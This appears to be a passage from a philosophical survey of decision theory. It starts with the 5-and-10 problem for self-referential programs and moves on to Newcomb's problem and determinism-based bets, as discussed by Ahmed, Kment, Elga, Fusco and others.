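The logician's "if" does not always cause this trouble. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* defends reading "if I take action a, the outcome will be x" as "either I don't take a, or the outcome will be x". Suppose an agent considers some worlds in which it takes the $5 and others in which it takes the $10. It will believe "if I take the $10, I get nothing" only if it gets nothing in every world it considers where it takes the $10. It gets $10 in all of those worlds, so it will reject the claim. The trouble starts when the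 agent can rule out one of its acts before it has finished comparing them.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. One adds a rule that the program must immediately take any option it proves it won't take. Taking the option would make the proven claim false, so if the program's proof system proves only truths, its search will never find such a proof. The rule also blocks the argument for C. To show that a proof of C would make the program take the $5, one would have to prove that the new rule won't make it take the $10 first. That would require the system to prove its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do. The program resembles Alexander's wise man, who might defy a prophet to show that he was free. It would act against its utility function in a situation that never arises, and this keeps the $10 open while it deliberates.

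Another repair is to have the program choose at random on rare occasions. Each option then has a probability above zero, so conditional expected utilities exist. However, the program then sometimes takes the $5 by design. It can also misjudge its options, in the same way as the walker with the neighbour, if random choices have different consequences from deliberate ones.

A third approach gives the program probabilities for its own output instead of proofs. A program that has not finished running can be uncertain about what it will do, just as someone can be uncertain about the thousandth digit of π before working it out. This helps only if the program stays uncertain until it has decided.

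The remaining proposals replace the logician's "if" with a counterfactual one. The program would then calculate what it would get if it took the $10, whether or not it will. This is easy in this game because the program can treat its choice as an input that could take either value, as Spohn recommends, and read off the payoffs of $5 and $10. The method is harder to apply when the program's surroundings contain a copy of it, or someone who has read its code. Its output is then a mathematical fact on which other things depend, and the program has to work out what else would be different if that fact were false. Nobody has yet found a generally accepted way to do this.

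## Decisions by an agent who believes its choice is determined

People face a similar difficulty when someone has studied them well enough to predict what they will do. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, Anna sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. We assume that each dollar is worth one unit of utility to Anna.

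| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An evidential theorist judges an act by what it is evidence for, and so uses the probability that the box contains the million given each act. A causal theorist judges an act by its effects. Since Anna's choice cannot change what is in the box, the causal theorist uses the same probability of the million, q, for both acts.

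| | Evidential expected utility | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 · 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 1,000,000q |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = 11,000 | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |

Causal theorists point out that a friend who could see into the opaque box would tell Anna to take both boxes, whatever he saw. Evidential theorists answer that people who take one box usually leave rich.

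Both sides agree on how much Anna values each outcome but disagree about which act ranks higher. So if she leaves the $1,000 behind, she acts against her utility function according to the causal theory but not the evidential one.

### A bet on the past

Newcomb's predictor is sometimes wrong. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed discusses decisions in which the past and the laws of nature take the predictor's place. Suppose Anna is certain that determinism is true and has to take one of two bets on P, the claim that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

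| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | +1 | −10 |

Anna cannot influence the past, so her causal expected utilities use the same probability q for P whichever bet she takes. The causal expected utility of Bet 1 is 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1, and that of Bet 2 is q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10. Bet 1's is higher by 9, whatever q is. But if she takes Bet 1, the past caused her to do so, so P is false and she loses 1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins 1. The evidential expected utilities are therefore −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, compares Bet 1 to a bet that one is not taking that very bet.

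Causal theorists are not troubled that people who take both of Newcomb's boxes also tend to do worse. But a few of those people leave with $1,001,000, whereas nobody in a deterministic world can win 10 from Bet 1. The helpful friend cannot help Anna here either. If he knew that P was true, he could tell her that Bet 1 would pay more, but he would also know that she was not going to take it.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, suspects that the wording of the case makes Bet 2 look better than it is. If P means only that Anna will take Bet 2, and not by chance, then she can make P false by taking Bet 1, and causal theorists can agree that she should take Bet 2. They can also agree if a bookmaker settles the bets by watching what she does, because her winnings then depend on her act and not on the past. To avoid both problems, P has to be a detailed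 description of the physical world thousands of years ago, and Anna has to care about whether it is true for its own sake. Schwarz thinks this version looks like Newcomb's problem, and he leans towards the choice that causal theorists recommend. This weakens Ahmed's example, since few people have firm views about what to do if they care where particles were thousands of years ago.

### A bet on the laws

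Ahmed's companion case is harder for causal theorists to dismiss, and Schwarz agrees with Ahmed's verdict on it. Suppose Anna is 90% sure that L, a deterministic system of laws, is true. She can affirm L or deny it. Speaking the truth has a utility of 1 for her, speaking falsely has a utility of 0, and she cares about nothing else. It seems obvious that she should affirm L.

To apply causal decision theory, however, we need to know what would have happened if Anna had made the other choice. Many causal theorists use Lewis's account, on which a small exception to the actual laws would have occurred shortly before the choice. Suppose L is true and Anna affirms it. If she had denied it, there would have been an exception to L, so L would have been false and her denial true. The table assumes that she thinks she is equally likely to affirm or deny L, and that if L is false, it would be false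 whatever she did.

| | Probability | Affirming would be worth | Denying would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she affirms it | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

Affirming L has an expected utility of 0.45 and denying it 0.55, so Anna should deny a theory that she is 90% sure is true. However we divide the 0.9 between the top two rows, the expected utility of denying L is higher by 0.1, which is the probability that L is false.

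### What would have been different

In a deterministic world, Anna can only work out what would follow from an act she rejects by supposing that the laws of nature had an exception, that the past was different, or that something impossible happened. Which of these she supposes affects what she should do.

| If she had chosen otherwise | Bet on the past | Bet on the laws |
|---|---|---|
| The past would have been the same, with a small exception to the laws | Bet 1 | Deny L |
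| The laws would have been the same, with a slightly different past | Bet 2 | Affirm L |
| Both would have been the same, which is impossible | Bet 1 | Affirm L |

Lewis's account, in the top row, has odd results outside decision theory too. Calum McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, repeats Cian Dorr's example of Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a true law. On Lewis's account, if someone had given Frank a glass of water during a debate, the law would have been false and Frank would have spent his career defending a mistake.

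Dorr prefers the supposition in the middle row, on which the past would have differed in tiny details all the way back. This gives the answers Ahmed wants in both cases. But Schwarz objects that although P would be true if Anna took Bet 2, it would not be true because she took it, so it is unclear why its truth should count in favour of the bet. Kment constructs a further bet, on whether the true laws and the world's actual state yesterday together guarantee that Anna takes Bet 2. Someone who holds the laws fixed has to treat this claim as unaffected by her choice. With the same payoffs as before, Bet 1 is again ahead by 9, and whoever takes it again loses 1.

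The supposition in the bottom row requires a theory of what would be true if something impossible happened. Gallow (2022) offers a related idea in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*. He notes that it sounds true to say that if you had chosen differently, the laws would not have been broken, and equally true to say that the universe would not have started differently. On his account of such sentences, both are true.

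Toby Solomon describes the difficulty more generally in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*. The reasoning behind taking both boxes gives some probability to cases where the act contradicts the circumstances, and we cannot sensibly assign a utility to a contradiction. He thinks a causal theorist must either assume, against the evidence, that her present choice is not predetermined, give up the argument for always taking both boxes, or let impossible outcomes count and accept the wrong answers in Ahmed's cases.

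### Elga's dilemma

Adam Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no way of supposing that an agent performs an act can give causal theorists everything they want. His proof covers any theory that values an act by the average utility of what might happen on the supposition that the agent performs it, including evidential decision theory and the standard causal theories.

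Let D be the claim that a certain deterministic system of laws is true, and suppose Anna thinks D more likely than not. Let H be the claim that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state which, given D, guarantees that she now raises her hand. She faces one of two decisions:

- **Laws:** Raising her hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. Speaking the truth is worth 1 to her.
- **Past:** The truth of H is worth a large amount M to her, and keeping her hand down is worth a small amount T.

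The decision about the past has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with M as the million and T as the thousand. A causal theorist will think Anna should raise her hand in the decision about the laws and keep it down in the decision about the past. The letters in this table stand for the probabilities of each combination under the two suppositions.

| Supposing that she | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
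|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and D together guarantee that she raises her hand, while D without H guarantees that she does not.

In the decision about the laws, raising her hand is worth a and keeping it down is worth d + f, so a must be greater than d + f. In the decision about the past, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. For keeping it down to be better however small T is, a + b cannot be greater than d. But then a cannot be greater than d, which contradicts the requirement that a be greater than d + f.

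Elga concludes that causal theorists must give up one of the two verdicts or stop valuing acts in this way. He does not say which they should choose.

### Changing the supposition or the probabilities

The proof assumes that Anna supposes things in the same way in both decisions. Elga mentions that Anna could instead hold the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past. McNamara develops a theory along these lines, in which the question that matters in a given context determines what we hold fixed. When Frank is debating whether L is a law, for example, we hold the truth of L fixed while imagining the glass of water. McNamara still thinks that people should take the equivalent of Bet 2 in the past case. McNamara's theory fits the way people talk, but a theory of choice also needs a rule for deciding which question matters. Elga points out that it is hard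 to see what the rule would be for a decision that mixes a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Melissa Fusco denies that the probabilities have to be the same in both decisions. In her example, a reliable predictor has left money for a woman who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey. He left $10 in Hoboken if he predicted that she would stay home, or $15 in Secaucus if he predicted that she would take the free bus there. If she is 75% confident that she will stay, and equally confident that he predicted it, staying is worth 0.75 · $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 · $15 = $3.75. But as she sets off for the bus, she becomes more confident that the money is in Secaucus, and by the time she arrives, going looks better.

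Learning about the prizes can therefore change what an agent expects to do, which changes her beliefs about what the predictor did. Fusco treats the laws of nature as a predictor. Anna may start with the same beliefs in both of Elga's decisions but become confident that she will raise her hand in one and keep it down in the other. The letters in the table would then stand for different values in the two decisions, and the contradiction would disappear.

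This answers Elga's proof, but it does not solve the problem with Lewis's way of supposing. In the example with L, denying is better by 0.1 even if Anna becomes certain that she will affirm. Fusco says her approach does not depend on whether the past or the laws would have been different. She may be right about the New Jersey case, where both predictions are possible whatever the woman does. But in the bet on the laws, the value of denying L depends on whether L would still have been true.

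### Disregarding results that would break the laws

Other philosophers keep most of causal decision theory but ignore impossible outcomes. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe Simone, who can bet on a claim about the past that she is 99% sure is true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. On an ordinary causal calculation, the bet is worth 0.99 · 10,000 − 0.01 · 10 = $9,899.90. But Simone knows that the claim, together with the laws, guarantees that she won't bet, so she can bet only if the claim is false, in which case she loses $10.

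Sandgren and Williamson accept that Simone would win the car if the claim were true and she bet. They think this gives her no reason to bet, because she could win only if the laws were different. They propose excluding each combination of act and circumstance that the agent knows would break the laws, then calculating the value of each act from the circumstances that remain. For Ahmed's bets, this gives Bet 1 a value of −1 and Bet 2 a value of +1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the method excludes nothing, so they still recommend taking both boxes.

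In a reply, *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon (2022) accepts that the method handles Ahmed's counterexamples but gives several reasons to doubt that it recommends two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure an agent must be that an outcome would break the laws before she ignores it. For example, they don't settle whether Anna should ignore winning 10 if she is only 99% sure that it would break the laws.

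The method also fails when a law-breaking way of winning is mixed with a lawful one. Kment imagines that someone tossed a coin yesterday with a 40% chance of heads. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Anna could lawfully win or lose either bet, so she strikes out nothing. If q is the probability of P, Bet 1 is worth 0.6q + 0.4 and Bet 2 is worth 0.6q, so Bet 1 looks better. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she wins only if the coin landed heads, with probability 0.4. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins if the coin landed tails, with probability 0.6.

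The bet on the laws also needs separate treatment, because Anna can affirm or deny L without breaking any law she can identify. In later work, Sandgren and Williamson propose further changes to deal with it.

### Holding fixed what the choice does not affect

Kment aims to handle all these cases with one principle. He thinks that when Anna compares her options, she should hold fixed every fact that her decision does not affect, including the laws and the past. Since she does not know all these facts, she should evaluate each act assuming that it is compatible with them. Her ranking will match the evidential one if she is certain that those facts determine her choice, and the causal one if she is certain that they do not. If she is unsure, the value of each act is a weighted average.

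On this view, Anna should take Bet 2 and, in the example above, affirm L. But she should also take only one box in Newcomb's problem if she is certain that her choice is determined. A tiny difference in belief can therefore greatly change what each act is worth. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there, and that the past and the laws give one of her acts a probability of 0.9999 without guaranteeing it. Taking both boxes is then worth 501,000 and taking one is worth 500,000. If she becomes certain that her choice is determined, taking both is worth 11,000 and taking one is worth 990,000.

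Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising. As long as the agent thinks both acts are compatible with the facts, she can infer nothing about the box from assuming that one of them is. Once she thinks only one is compatible, she can infer from the same assumption which act she will perform, and so what the predictor probably did. This explains why the jump occurs, but it probably won't persuade someone who doubts that 0.9999 and 1 should lead to different choices.

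Another of Kment's examples reveals a larger cost. Anna knows that exactly one of these claims is true:

- L is true, and the past and the laws guarantee that she denies it (probability 0.6).
- L is true, and the past and the laws guarantee that she affirms it (probability 0.1).
- L is false, and nothing guarantees what she does (probability 0.3).

Affirming L is incompatible with the claim that has probability 0.6. L is true in 0.1 of the remaining 0.4, so affirming it is worth 1/4. The same calculation for denying L leaves 0.9, of which L is false in 0.3, so denying it is worth 1/3. Kment concludes that Anna should deny L, although she is 70% sure that it is true. He also stipulates that her choice is no evidence about L, so if she affirms it, she should still be 70% sure that she is right. He finds his conclusion plausible on reflection and says that anyone who takes both of Newcomb's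 boxes already ignores evidence of this kind. But this will not reassure people who thought it obvious that one should bet on what is probably true.

### Whether the worse bet is an option

James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, thinks Anna faces no real choice if the laws determine which bet she takes, and that whatever she does, she could not have done better. He says she can still make genuine decisions about ordinary matters, such as whether to take an umbrella, because what she stands to gain there does not depend on claims that settle her choice. In his view, if she is unsure about determinism, she should compare the bets only on the assumption that it is false.

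Sandgren and Williamson object that caring about whether determinism is true should not change whether someone is making a decision. Kment adds an example in which Anna is almost certain that determinism is true and can bet on it or against it. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If Anna ignores the possibility that determinism is true, she will bet against it to win the dollar, which seems absurd.

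Ahmed's draft *Causal Decision Theory is false* makes the opposite assumption. The bettor believes that she is free to take either bet, and that at every past time there was already a cause that determined which one she would take. On Ahmed's evidential view, she can deliberate by thinking of herself as choosing between two roads that were always separate, rather than standing at a fork where one past leads to two futures. P was always true on one road and always false on the other. Each road is possible as far as she knows, so she can compare them without supposing that any law is broken. But she has to treat the unknown past as part of what she is choosing, although she has no influence over it. In Newcomb's problem, the same attitude leads her to give up $1,000.

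Sandgren and Williamson also allow that Anna can take Bet 1, in the compatibilist sense, even though they ignore the 10 she would win if P were true. Lewis's view of freedom supports this, since taking the bet would not itself break a law. Fusco treats both bets as open if Anna can make herself more confident of either one at will. If she cannot, Fusco thinks Joyce may be right that she has no decision to make. Kment takes no position on whether Anna is free to perform an act that the facts rule out. He asks her only to evaluate the act as if the facts allowed it.

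None of these views implies that Anna could take Bet 1 while ranking Bet 2 higher. If she follows Ahmed's advice, Bet 2 is worth 1 to her and Bet 1 is worth −1. If she took Bet 1 instead, she might have had different beliefs or desires, followed a different decision theory, or failed to act on her ranking. If she is sure that she always acts on her ranking, then as far as she knows, every past that leads her to take Bet 1 also gives her a different ranking.
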